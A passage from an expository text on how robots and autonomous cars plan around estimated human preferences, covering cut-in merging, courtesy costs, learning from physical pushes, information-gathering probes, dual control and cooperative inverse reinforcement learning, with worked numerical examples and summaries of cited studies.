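| Treats the driver as an obstacle | 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
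| Predicts braking, ignores its own influence | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Predicts braking and counts its own influence | 16 | 8 | −56 |

The car that relies most on θ̂ does best when the estimate is right and by far the worst when it is wrong. With a correct estimate for this driver, it would have taken about 1.8 metres and scored 0.9.

This problem is systematic, because the planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. If θ̂ overstates how readily a driver yields, plans that depend on yielding get inflated scores, and the planner is more likely to choose them. An error in the other direction does much less damage here. A car that planned for the stubborn driver and met the accommodating one would earn about 1.7 instead of 8. It would lose about 6 points by being too cautious, compared with about 57 by being too confident.

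Sadigh writes that relying on one estimate made offline "is bound to run into problems". Some drivers are more aggressive than the modeled driver and wouldn't brake when the car merged in front of them. The same driver may also behave differently at times, for instance when distracted by a phone. The planner assumes that the driver knows what the car is about to do, but a distracted driver may not, and could fail to brake even with exactly the weights in θ̂.

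Replanning doesn't correct θ̂ here, just as it didn't for the robot arm that was pushed away from the laptop. If the driver holds a steady speed as the car starts to merge, the car's next prediction uses the right positions but still assumes the driver is about to brake. As the gap closes, the penalty for a collision may grow large enough for the car to abandon the merge, though by then it may have to brake hard. If it drops back and tries again, it will still predict that this driver will brake.

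Other planners estimate whether a driver will yield. In *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (2021), a classifier uses current positions and speeds to calculate the probability that a driver will yield, and the car uses that probability to choose its model of the driver. The classifier's weights are fixed, but its output can change as the driver speeds up or closes the gap. Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, infer a driver's risk tolerance from how they drive. In their merging simulations, the car yielded to aggressive drivers and kept further away from them.

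### Selfish cars and the courtesy term

A car can also behave badly when θ̂ is right. In the cut-in example, the accommodating driver brakes enough to restore 12 metres and is still 4 metres short. The car's reward counts the shortage but not the braking. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, argue that a selfish objective did little harm while autonomous cars kept out of people's way. The same objective leads a car to cut people off once it can predict that they will give way.

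Their remedy is to charge the car for the inconvenience it causes. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed:

C_R = C_self + λ · max{0, C_H − C_alt}

C_self is the car's own cost, C_H is the driver's cost given what the car does, and C_alt is what the driver's cost would have been in some better alternative. The car's penalty is the amount by which C_H exceeds C_alt, scaled by the weight λ. Adding the driver's whole cost instead would penalize the car for trouble it had not caused. The car also gets no reward for making the driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues base this on prospect theory, a theory of decision-making in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

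The result depends on the choice of alternative. Sun and colleagues consider a world without the car, a world in which the car does everything it can to help the driver, and a world in which it carries on as before. All three give the same result in many situations, but they differ when the driver wants to turn right into the path of the oncoming car. If the alternative is that the car carries on, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so going first leaves the driver no worse off and the car does so. With either of the other alternatives, the car brakes and lets the driver turn.

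In simulated lane changes, a larger λ made the car leave more room when it merged ahead of the driver, and at a higher starting speed a courteous car merged behind. At an intersection, it let the driver pass before turning left. The result was stranger on a two-way road where an obstacle forced the car into the oncoming lane. With λ high enough, the car backed up to block a third vehicle behind it so that the oncoming driver could get through undisturbed. The courtesy term applied only to the oncoming driver, and Sun and colleagues concede that the manoeuvre may not be practical on real roads.

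They also tested whether people drive this way, using 153 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. They fitted two cost functions, one with the courtesy term and one without, to 100 of the lane changes and used both to predict the other 53. The paths predicted with courtesy were closer to the real ones and left more space for the driver behind. Because these 53 were not used in fitting, the improvement isn't just from having an extra weight to adjust. But they didn't try any other extra feature, so another feature might have improved the predictions as much.

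λ is still difficult to set. Engineers can learn it from human drivers, but Sun and colleagues warn that a good model of how people drive may not be what a car should optimise. This warning is consistent with the driving-style study.

Courtesy gives some protection against errors in θ̂, because a car that asks less of a driver loses less if the driver refuses. In the cut-in example, with undisturbed driving as the alternative and λ = 0.1, the car takes about 7.3 metres instead of 16. If it meets the stubborn driver, its own reward is about −7.6 instead of −56. But its prediction is still just as wrong, and it calculates the driver's inconvenience from the same θ̂. The scale of θ̂ is another problem, because engineers cannot use recorded behaviour to separate how much people care from how consistently they act. If they fitted each driver separately with the noise level fixed, an erratic driver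 would get smaller weights than a steady one. The car would then calculate a smaller inconvenience for the erratic driver and leave that driver less room.

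## Updating the estimate during the task

A planner that learns online treats a driver's steady speed during a cut-in as evidence that θ̂ is wrong for this driver. It starts from the offline estimate, revises it after each observation and plans again with the result. Written out in full, Dragan's belief update is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)

The robot's action, u_R, appears in the likelihood because it affects how much the robot can learn from a response. Suppose offline data make it 90% likely that the driver in the cut-in example is accommodating and restores three-quarters of each metre the car takes, and 10% likely that the driver is stubborn and restores a quarter. The car moves 1 metre into the gap and the driver doesn't brake at all. Under the noisily rational model with the weights used earlier, a stubborn driver is about 2.7 times as likely as an accommodating one to respond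 this way, so the probability that the driver is accommodating falls to 77%. If the car had moved in 2 metres, a stubborn driver would have been about 55 times as likely not to brake, and the probability would have fallen to 14%.

The car then has to plan with this belief. At 77%, a car that plans for the most likely driver still takes 16 metres, for an expected reward of about −6.8. A car that averages its reward over both drivers takes 5.6 metres, for an expected reward of 2.8. Averaging requires the car to predict a response from every possible driver, so designers often use a single best estimate instead. With either method, the car chooses its move as though it would learn nothing more about the driver.

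### Inference from part of a movement

The likelihood applies to a complete sequence of actions, but a robot that waits for the end of a movement often learns too late to help. An owner's hand halfway across the table may be heading for the mug or for the phone beside it. To use the half it has seen, the robot has to add up the probabilities of all the ways the movement could continue:

P(u_H(0:t) | x, u_R, θ) = ∫ P(u_H | x, u_R, θ) du_H(t+1:T)

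Here u_H(0:t) is the part the robot has seen and u_H(t+1:T) is the part still to come. Dragan describes two shortcuts. When only the person's goal is unknown, the Laplace approximation gives a simple formula for the integral. For driving, Dragan's group assumed that people plan only a short way ahead, so a short stretch of driving counts as a complete sequence.

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, use another shortcut. For each possible goal, they give higher scores to positions nearer that goal. They then model the probability that a person heading there takes a given step as increasing exponentially with the score of the position it leads to. The score already accounts for the rest of the route, so the robot can update its belief after every step without computing an integral.

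### What replanning adds and what inference adds

This is the 234-person experiment that Dragan summarises. After excluding people who failed attention checks and a few affected by an error, Liu and colleagues analysed data from 196. Each puzzle had five or six targets on a screen. Either partner could complete some alone, while others needed both partners there at once. Participants clicked a target, their avatar moved to it, and the robot chose its own target. Everyone did 45 trials, 15 with each of three robots.

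The fixed robot could still adjust its plan slightly. It dropped targets the person had already completed and replanned if both partners ended up waiting at different joint targets. The reactive robot replanned after each target but had no more information than the fixed one about where the person was heading, so comparing the two isolates the effect of replanning. The predictive robot replanned while the person was still moving, so comparing it with the reactive robot isolates the benefit of knowing the person's goal early.

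Half the participants worked with a predictive robot that received their goal from the software as soon as they clicked. For the other half, the robot had to infer the goal from the avatar's motion.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Time saved per puzzle | Gain in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive over fixed | Replanning after every target | 0.52 s | 0.72 |
| Predictive with the true goal over reactive | Knowing the goal early, without errors | 0.69 s | 1.44 |
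| Predictive with an inferred goal over reactive | Inferring the goal early, with errors | 0.47 s | 0.91 |

The robot that inferred the person's goal was wrong about it about 27% of the time, and up to 41% in some puzzles, yet it saved about two-thirds as much time as the robot that knew the goal. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast replanning limits the damage from a wrong prediction. The robot plans as if the most probable goal were certain and the person would play perfectly, but it abandons that plan as soon as the person does something else. Mistakes also do little harm in this task, because at worst the robot briefly heads for the wrong target. A car that overestimates how readily a driver yields, however, may have no time to correct the mistake.

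The time savings depend on the choice of puzzles. Liu and colleagues picked layouts where simulations predicted a large difference between the reactive and predictive robots, including some that favoured each. They also made the avatar follow a curved path, partly so that the inferring robot would make mistakes. Participants couldn't steer the avatar, so the experiment didn't test whether the robot could interpret a person's own movements.

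### Learning from a push

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) had a robot arm learn reward weights from the force a person applied to it while it carried an object. This is harder than learning only the next target.

The exact problem is a POMDP with θ hidden, and the reward at each moment is

r = θ·φ(x, u_R, u_H) − λ‖u_H‖²

where φ is the list of feature values and the second term charges for the person's effort. A push is an observation about θ, although it also moves the arm and reduces the reward. The noisily rational model makes a push more likely the more reward it leads to, assuming that the robot behaves ideally from then on.

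Bajcsy and colleagues simplify this so that an arm with seven joints can respond in real time. They separate estimation from control by assuming that the robot will learn θ exactly at the next time step, an approximation called QMDP. Under this assumption, gathering information has no value, so the robot never acts just to learn about θ. They also replace the full belief with its most probable value, θ̂. Finally, they separate planning from tracking. A planner finds the best complete path under θ̂, and a controller pulls the arm along that path like a spring, giving way when someone pushes.

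A push happens at one moment, while the reward function scores whole paths. The method therefore converts the push into a path the person might have intended. It bends the planned path, ξ_R, in the direction of the push and keeps the two ends where they were, which gives a corrected path, ξ_H. The update compares the feature totals Φ of the two paths:

θ̂(t+1) = θ̂(t) + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

The sign is positive because θ multiplies features in a reward. If the corrected path has more of a feature than the planned one, the weight on that feature goes up.

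For the robot with the mug, let the feature be its distance from the laptop, scaled from 0 to 1. The weight θ̂ starts at 0, and α is 2. The planned path has a feature value of 0.2, and the owner's push raises it to 0.5, so θ̂ rises to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The robot replans the whole path with the new weight, and the feature value is 0.4. A second, gentler push to 0.5 raises θ̂ to 0.8. If the best path under that weight has a feature value of 0.5, the owner can stop pushing.

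This rule comes from maximising

θ·Σ(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − ‖θ − θ̂(0)‖²/2α

The first term favours weights under which the corrected paths score higher than the planned ones, and the second keeps the estimate near its starting value. Because the first term is linear in θ, it moves the peak of the belief but leaves the implied variance at α, so the robot never becomes more certain of θ̂, however many times the owner pushes the arm. The estimate also doesn't change when the owner leaves the arm alone, because the two paths are then identical. A full Bayesian update would treat the lack of a push as evidence of approval, just as the car treated the lack of braking as evidence of stubbornness.

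Losey and colleagues used simulations to measure part of the reward lost through these simplifications. They compared the rule with a QMDP version that kept a belief over two possible weights. When the simulated person followed the assumed model, regret, the reward lost compared with ideal behaviour, was 0.62 for the rule and 0.55 for the QMDP version. The difference is small, but both versions separate estimation from control, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of that separation.

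### Ten people and a robot arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup, but its objective was faulty, so it tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another, and carried it over a laptop in a third. Participants corrected the arm while it moved. They did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that used the same controller but never changed θ̂.

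With the learning robot, participants applied significantly less force (F(1,116) = 86.29, p < .0001) and spent significantly less time pushing (F(1,116) = 75.52, p < .0001). The robot also did the tasks significantly better (F(1,116) = 21.85, p < .0001). On a seven-point scale, it averaged 5.10 for understanding what people wanted, while the other robot averaged 1.70. The average scores for requiring little effort were 5.10 and 1.25, and those for collaboration were 4.80 and 1.80.

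Participants found the learning robot no easier to anticipate than the one that never learned (ratings of 4.70 and 4.90, p = .82). One person said that after a hard enough push the learning robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". A robot that always returns to the same path is easy to predict. Losey and colleagues replanned from the start of the path each time so that the person could feel whether the robot still planned to go somewhere else. If they had replanned from wherever the arm had ended up, it would have offered no resistance.

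The study is good evidence that learning from pushes works better than ignoring them when the robot starts with the wrong objective. It is weaker evidence that the robot can learn what people want, because the researchers chose the objective and showed participants the path to aim for. Each task also had only one unknown weight. If the robot starts with the right objective, learning could make it perform worse, for example if it mistakes an accidental bump for a correction.

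### Pushes that change the wrong weight

When several weights are unknown, even a deliberate push can teach the robot something the person didn't mean. Someone who presses the arm down towards the table may also tilt the cup, and the rule will adjust the weight on tilt too. Losey and colleagues tried changing only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. In simulation, this reduced the average number of time steps during which a clumsy person had to correct the robot from 5.24 to 3.56.

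They then tested both rules on 12 people. When the cup's angle and height both needed correcting, the restricted rule ended with significantly more accurate weights (p < .0001). When only the height was wrong, the rules didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, and the restricted rule left the cup significantly further from the right height (p < .001). In both tasks, the restricted rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. But it didn't significantly reduce the force or time they used to correct the robot, and the arm's paths were about equally good overall under both rules.

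The original rule also treats each push as separate evidence. Someone who moves the arm away from the laptop and then straightens the cup may intend the two pushes as one correction, with the second repairing a side effect of the first. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the method to learn from the whole sequence. The same update could also use other kinds of evidence. Bajcsy lists comparisons, language and the use of an off-switch in *Sources of human feedback*.

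### Nudging a driver to see what happens

The arm learns only when someone pushes it. A car that keeps its distance from other drivers also learns little, because attentive and distracted drivers behave much alike on an empty stretch of road. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had a car provoke reactions that would help it tell the two kinds of driver apart.

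Their car keeps a belief over two types of driver, attentive and distracted, because a belief over every possible set of weights would be too expensive to maintain. They fitted a general driver model by IRL, then created the distracted type by lowering its weight on avoiding collisions. The planner predicts how each type would respond to a manoeuvre and favours manoeuvres for which the responses differ. In Dragan's notation, the car chooses the plan that maximises

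R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R; θ̂)) + λ(H(b) − E[H(b′)])

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the car is sure of the driver's type and highest when all types are equally likely. The first term is the ordinary reward under the current estimate. The second is a bonus for the amount of uncertainty the car expects to remove. In the original paper, λ multiplies the task reward instead of the bonus, so there a larger λ means less probing.

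Suppose the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, which is one bit of uncertainty. An attentive driver brakes for a nudge 90% of the time and a distracted one 20%. If the driver brakes, the probability of "attentive" rises to 82%, and if not, it falls to 11%. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.60 bits, so the nudge earns a bonus of 0.40λ. Staying in lane earns no bonus if both types respond to it in the same way. The car will therefore nudge whenever doing so reduces its ordinary reward by less than 0.40λ.

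Sadigh and colleagues compared this planner with one that updated the same belief but didn't try to gather information. On a highway, the information-gathering car edged into the driver's lane or braked in front of the driver, and at an intersection it inched forward. Eight people aged 21 to 26 encountered each car in a driving simulator while either paying attention to the road or playing a game on a phone.

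The active car's estimates were significantly more accurate than the passive car's for both attentive and distracted drivers (p < .0001 for each). Averaged over the two cars, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was .66 for attentive drivers and .34 for distracted ones. The active car also adjusted its behavior with distracted drivers by moving back into its own lane, braking less sharply, or backing away from the intersection.

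The passive car was a weak baseline because it gathered little evidence about the driver. It had no reason to approach the driver in any of the three scenarios, and it sat still at the intersection. A car that had to merge anyway would get some of the same evidence without probing. Sadigh and colleagues also measured only the accuracy of the belief, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more accurate belief improved the car's driving. They write that estimating the driver's state "is not the end goal".

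### Why a bonus is not the value of the answer

The entropy bonus depends on how much the belief is likely to change, regardless of whether the car can use the information. In the last example, suppose merging earns 10 points if the driver is attentive and loses 30 if the driver is distracted, while waiting earns nothing. At even odds the car should wait. If it nudges first and merges only when the driver brakes, it can expect 0.45 × 10 − 0.10 × 30 = 1.5 points, so the nudge is worth up to 1.5 points. If a failed merge would lose 50 points instead, the same calculation gives −0.5, so the car should wait even if the driver brakes. The nudge is then worth nothing, as it is when the car is about to leave the highway. The entropy bonus is 0.40λ in all of these cases.

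λ therefore acts as an exchange rate between bits and points, and no single rate suits every situation. Sadigh and colleagues chose theirs by experiment. Too much weight on information makes a car bother drivers for answers it doesn't need, and too little leaves it hanging back when a small nudge would settle an important question. Some planners that approximate the joint problem, like Hu and Fisac's, get probing without a separate bonus.

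The bonus also requires a reasonable model of each type of driver. If a cautious driver freezes when a car edges over, and so keeps a steady speed, the robot will take this as evidence of distraction. A stronger nudge would only make the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Probing a whole crowd

The method of Sadigh and colleagues solves a nested optimisation for each driver, which is slow even with one driver. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, extended probing to a robot moving through a crowd. They replaced the nested problem with a neural network that predicts how someone with a given personality will walk. The robot keeps a separate belief about each person it sees, and its objective sums the expected reduction in entropy across these beliefs. It therefore tends to approach the people whose personalities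 it has estimated with least certainty. Each planning step took 0.46 seconds with 30 people, while the earlier method took about 0.3 seconds with one person and half the planning horizon.

In simulation, probing reduced the error in estimated personality by an average of 29.2% and the remaining uncertainty by 79.9%. A robot can therefore become much more certain of its estimate without an equal gain in accuracy. Probing helped most when few people were present. With one person in a ring-shaped corridor, the error was 1.67 with probing and 3.46 without it, while with 100 people it was 1.85 with probing and 2.13 without. People in a dense crowd constantly have to avoid one another, so a robot can learn from watching them without probing.

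Most of these simulated people followed the same kind of model that the robot used to predict them. When Ji and colleagues switched the simulated walkers to a different model, the robot could still tell the groups apart but overestimated the aggressiveness of people with average personalities. To save time, the planner predicts each person's path from the average personality under its belief. If that belief is split between very shy and very aggressive, the robot will plan for a moderate personality, even though its belief gives that a low probability.

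Ji and colleagues then had 20 people each steer a dot through a simulated crowd that contained the robot, and compared the robot's estimates with a personality questionnaire. The robot put 14 of the 20 people (70%) in the correct one of two groups. Always guessing the larger group would have been right for 11 of them (55%), and a guesser with a 55% chance of being right about each person would do at least as well as the robot about 13% of the time. The estimates of individual traits correlated moderately with the questionnaire scores (.47).

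In a second test, the same participants, rather than the robot, judged the personality of highlighted walkers in videos of simulated crowds. They were right 81.5% of the time when a probing robot was in the crowd and 63.9% when the robot was passive. So probing drew out more revealing behaviour, at least from simulated walkers.

### Whether people accept being probed

A probe burdens the other driver, who has to brake or swerve for a car that may not need the space. The formula counts that burden only if the car's ordinary reward includes it. Sadigh and colleagues didn't test whether people would accept being probed, and they warn that people might not always react well. They also suggest that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when probed, so the probe would change the type it was meant to measure. Their model rules this out by treating the driver's type as constant. A driver's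 type can also change within seconds without any influence from the car, as when the driver puts down a phone, and an update that never discounts old evidence may be slow to reflect the change.

Ji and colleagues asked their 20 participants whether any of the other dots had behaved unacceptably, and 80% said no. This is weak evidence that the method keeps people comfortable, though they treat it as proof. They had set the robot to seek less interaction for this study, participants didn't know that any of the dots might be a robot, and nobody had to step out of the way of a real machine. The four who reported unacceptable behaviour may have been complaining about one of the ordinary dots.

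Consent is a separate problem. A person who pushes a robot arm has chosen to give it information, but a pedestrian has not agreed to let a robot cross their path to estimate how neurotic they are, and may never find out that it did. Ji and colleagues suggest that a robot could keep only the proportions of each personality type in the crowd and discard the individual estimates. This would limit what the robot stores about people, but it would still have to probe them one by one to get the proportions.

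## What is lost when estimation and control are separated

The robot arm that Bajcsy and colleagues built updates its estimate of the person's reward parameters after every push, but it plans each path as if later pushes would provide no new information. In some problems, a robot can plan this way without performing any worse.

### When separation is free

The best-known case is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. Here the next state depends linearly on the current state and the control input, sensor readings depend linearly on the state, all the noise follows a bell curve, and costs grow with the square of the error and of the effort:

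x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + v(t)

expected cost = E[Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu)]

The state is x, the control input is u, the sensor reading is y, and w and v are noise. The matrices A, B, C, Q and R are known, but the controller can't measure x directly.

According to the separation principle, engineers can design the best controller for this problem in two independent parts. The first is the Kalman filter, which turns the readings into an estimate x̂ and doesn't depend on the costs. The second applies the input −K·x̂, where K doesn't depend on the noise and is the same as it would be if the state were known exactly. It is therefore optimal to act on the point estimate as though it were known to be true, which is called certainty equivalence.

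An example with one number shows why. Suppose the owner wants the mug at some point θ along a shelf, and the cost is the squared distance from that point. If the robot's belief about θ has mean m and variance s², the expected cost of putting the mug at x is

E[(x − θ)²] = (x − m)² + s²

The robot can remove the first term by aiming at m. The second term comes from the robot's uncertainty. If the readings are equally accurate whatever the robot does, no action will reduce this term, so the robot has no reason to act in order to learn.

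Most of these conditions fail when θ is a set of human reward weights. LQG control assumes an uncertain state and known cost weights, but here the robot doesn't know the cost weights. The reward is also rarely a squared distance. If the owner wants the mug either at the desk or in the kitchen, minimizing expected squared error would put it somewhere in the corridor. And under the noisily rational model, people's choices depend on θ nonlinearly, through an exponential.

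The most important difference is that the robot's actions affect how much it learns. In the cut-in example, the car learned far more from a driver's failure to brake if it had moved in 2 metres instead of 1.

### Actions that steer and inform

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum studied problems of this kind around 1960. He called the subject dual control because each control input both steers the system and reveals something about it, though the input that steers best may reveal little.

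Suppose a controller wants to bring a state x to zero, but doesn't know how strongly the system responds to its input:

next x = x + g·u + noise

If the belief about g has mean m and variance s², the expected squared error after one step is

(x + m·u)² + s²u² + the variance of the noise

Certainty equivalence leaves out the middle term and gives u = −x/m. The input that minimises the whole expression is −m·x/(m² + s²), which is smaller in magnitude. Control theorists call this reduction caution, and it is also why the car that averaged over both kinds of driver took 5.6 metres of the gap instead of 16.

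But a small input reveals little about g, because the noise hides its effect. If the controller has more steps to take, it may do better to push harder now and use what it learns later, which control theorists call probing. An optimal dual controller weighs caution against probing in one calculation:

V(x, b) = max over u of E[r(x, u; θ) + V(x′, b′)]

V is the most reward the robot can expect from here on, given the state x and the belief b. The second term contains b′, the robot's belief after it sees what happens next. A planner that separates estimation from control uses b instead, so the information an action would provide can't raise the value the planner computes for that action.

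### The desk, the kitchen or the side table

Suppose the home robot has a mug that its owner wants at the desk with probability 0.6 and in the kitchen with probability 0.4. The right delivery is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Leaving the mug on a side table is worth 0.5 either way. The robot can also ask, which subtracts 0.1 because it interrupts the owner.

A robot that plans with only the most likely θ treats the desk as certain. It calculates a reward of 1 for delivering there and 0.9 for asking first, so it delivers without asking. Its actual expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

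A robot that averages over its belief correctly values the desk at 0.2, values the kitchen at −0.2, and chooses the side table, which it values at 0.5. But if it treats the belief as final, it still counts the question as a penalty with no benefit.

A robot that plans for what it would learn by asking expects to deliver the correct mug whichever answer it gets. Its expected reward is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for asking. Without asking, its expected reward is at most 0.5, so asking is worthwhile as long as the penalty is less than 0.5.

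Acting on the mode instead of the whole belief therefore loses 0.3, and ignoring what the robot could learn loses another 0.4. Both losses shrink as the robot becomes more certain:

| Probability of the desk | Plans on the likeliest θ | Averages over the belief | Counts what asking reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

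Above 0.75, delivering to the desk is also best under the full belief, so averaging makes no difference. Above 0.95, asking the question loses more than it gains, and a fixed estimate does as well as anything else.

The figure of 0.9 also assumes that the robot always understands the answer. If it hears the right room only 80% of the time, it should deliver to the desk when it hears "desk", but when it hears "kitchen" it is still unsure enough that it should choose the side table. Its expected reward is then 0.62 before the penalty for asking and 0.52 after, barely better than not asking. The loss from separation therefore depends on both how uncertain the robot is and how well it can interpret people.

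### When the average is enough

A robot doesn't always need the whole belief to avoid the first loss. Let θ be 1 if the owner wants the mug at the desk and −1 if the owner wants it in the kitchen. The desk is then worth θ, the kitchen −θ and the side table 0.5. The mean of θ is 0.2. No owner has that value, but a robot that plans as if θ were exactly 0.2 still makes the right choice, the side table, as does the robot that averages over its belief.

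Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this by extending a 2007 result of Ramachandran and Amir. Once a robot can learn nothing more about θ, its best policy is the one that maximises reward under the mean of its belief. For a reward that is linear in θ, the argument takes one line. If Φ is the list of feature totals that a plan produces, then

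E[θ·Φ] = E[θ]·E[Φ]

The two sides are equal because Φ doesn't depend on θ, but they are no longer equal when the robot can ask. Suppose d is 1 for a delivery to the desk and −1 for a delivery to the kitchen. A robot that asks first always makes d match θ, so the average of θ·d is 1, while the product of the averages of θ and d is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The robot gains the difference by letting its plan depend on what it will learn. A planner with a fixed θ can't represent this dependence, whatever value engineers choose for θ.

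Φ also depends on θ when the robot is predicting a person, because θ then determines what the person does. Planning on the mean weights is therefore no longer optimal, though it is a decent shortcut in the cut-in example. With 77% confidence that the driver is accommodating, a car that planned this way would take about 7.5 metres and expect a reward of 2.5, slightly less than the 2.8 it would expect if it planned by averaging its reward over both possible drivers.

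The result suggests an easy improvement to estimate-then-control for a robot that serves someone. Engineers who have a belief over θ should give the planner the mean of that belief instead of its peak. The mean and peak are the same for a symmetrical belief with one peak, and differ most when the belief has two peaks, as it does here, or a long tail on one side.

### A game in which the person can teach

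In the mug example, the owner only answers questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the original assistance game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the person also has a reason to help the robot learn. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes CIRL as partly a response to a large-scale estimate-then-control plan that people had discussed for AI systems in general: run IRL on a large record of human behaviour, then train a system to maximise the inferred reward.

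A CIRL game has a set of world states, sets of actions for the person and the robot, the probabilities of the next state given both actions, a set Θ of possible reward parameters, a starting distribution over states and parameters, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). θ is drawn at random at the start and stays fixed throughout the game, and only the person sees it. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see each other's action.

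The robot's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and it learns only what that reward is. This is different from adopting the person's tastes as its own. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee should not try to get coffee for itself.

The person teaches when a better-informed robot will bring them both more reward later, and the robot investigates for the same reason. Neither gets a separate bonus for teaching or learning.

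To find the best pair of strategies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a POMDP for a single imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees everything that both players see, and gives the robot an action and the person a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible θs. Some best pair of strategies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, so the players can ignore the rest of the history. In games where both players have private information, a coordinator must track each player's whole history, which makes the problem exponentially harder.

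The problem is still hard because the number of rules the coordinator can choose from grows quickly. If a person has three possible gestures and the mug has two possible destinations, there are nine possible rules for the person. With ten destinations, there are 59,049. The solution also assumes that the person and the robot agreed on their rules beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality".

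### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-phase version of the game to study learning from demonstration. The robot watches the person demonstrate in the learning phase, then works alone in the deployment phase. Estimate-then-control is the right approach in this setting if the person demonstrates as an expert, choosing whatever earns the most reward at that moment. The robot's best response is then to compute its belief about the reward by IRL and plan with the mean of that belief.

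Their example shows why the person might not. A person and a robot make office supplies. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Acting as an expert demonstrator, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is below 0.5, plans using the mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each item, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. The person gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.10 afterwards.

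By the same calculation, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51, so the person should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The robot's replies are still optimal when the person teaches this way, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

This proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal teaching, but the average loss in the example is tiny. Over all values of θ, the expert and the robot earn 69 in total, and good teaching raises that by about 0.27. Most people in this example have clear preferences, which an expert demonstration conveys well enough.

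The loss was much larger in an experiment with a simulated robot on a grid. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each a smooth bump around a known point. A program played the person and steered the robot for the first half of the time. The robot then started from a random position and acted on what it had inferred. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The teaching program chose the path τ that maximised

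θ·Φ(τ) − η‖Φ_θ − Φ(τ)‖²

where Φ_θ is the list of feature totals that the robot would expect, on average, from someone with weights θ. The first term is the reward of the demonstration itself, and the second penalises paths that would mislead an IRL algorithm. The resulting path visited both of the areas with high reward.

*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports the robot's average regret across 500 random sets of weights, measured against planning with the true weights. With 3 features, regret fell from 11.3 after expert demonstrations to 0.2 after teaching. With 10 features, it fell from 16.1 to 4.3, although the distance between the inferred and true rewards fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. The robot planned much better with an estimate that was only slightly more accurate, presumably because teaching corrected the errors that mattered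 for planning.

No people took part, and the teaching program had the exact value of θ and the robot's rule for interpreting each path. Human teachers have neither, so these figures show how much a near-ideal teacher could achieve. The benefit also depended on how much noise the robot's model assumed in the demonstrations. The robot learned nothing when its model assumed random behaviour. It also could not learn much when the model assumed perfect behaviour, because many different weights have the same best path.

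Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach instead of performing the task as well as they can. This matters when people deliberately demonstrate a task to a robot. The driver in Sadigh's recordings wasn't trying to teach a car anything, so the expert assumption is more reasonable for those data. But if an owner carries the mug in an exaggerated arc to show that the laptop matters, a robot that assumes the arc is the best path could learn to stay 60 centimetres from the laptop when 30 would do.

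Teaching also requires the two sides to understand each other. Hadfield-Menell proves that two strategies can each be the best reply to the other and still earn less than another pair. Suppose the owner could nod towards the right room. If the robot ignores nods, the owner has no reason to nod, and if the owner never nods, the robot has no reason to watch for it. The mug then ends up on the side table. In a related problem, where the person is also learning what is best, Hadfield-Menell found that using actions purely as a code can work as well as any strategy, but can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the actions differently than the person intended.

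### Plans that depend on a later answer

In the two-phase game, the robot cannot consult anyone once it starts work. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares that arrangement with one in which the person is still there. Rohin Shah explained the argument in a 2022 interview on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL. In what he calls reward learning, one module infers what the person wants and passes its conclusion, which may be a whole probability distribution, to a second module that acts on it. In what he calls assistance, a single module does both. The two are equivalent when the robot finishes all its communication before it starts to act.

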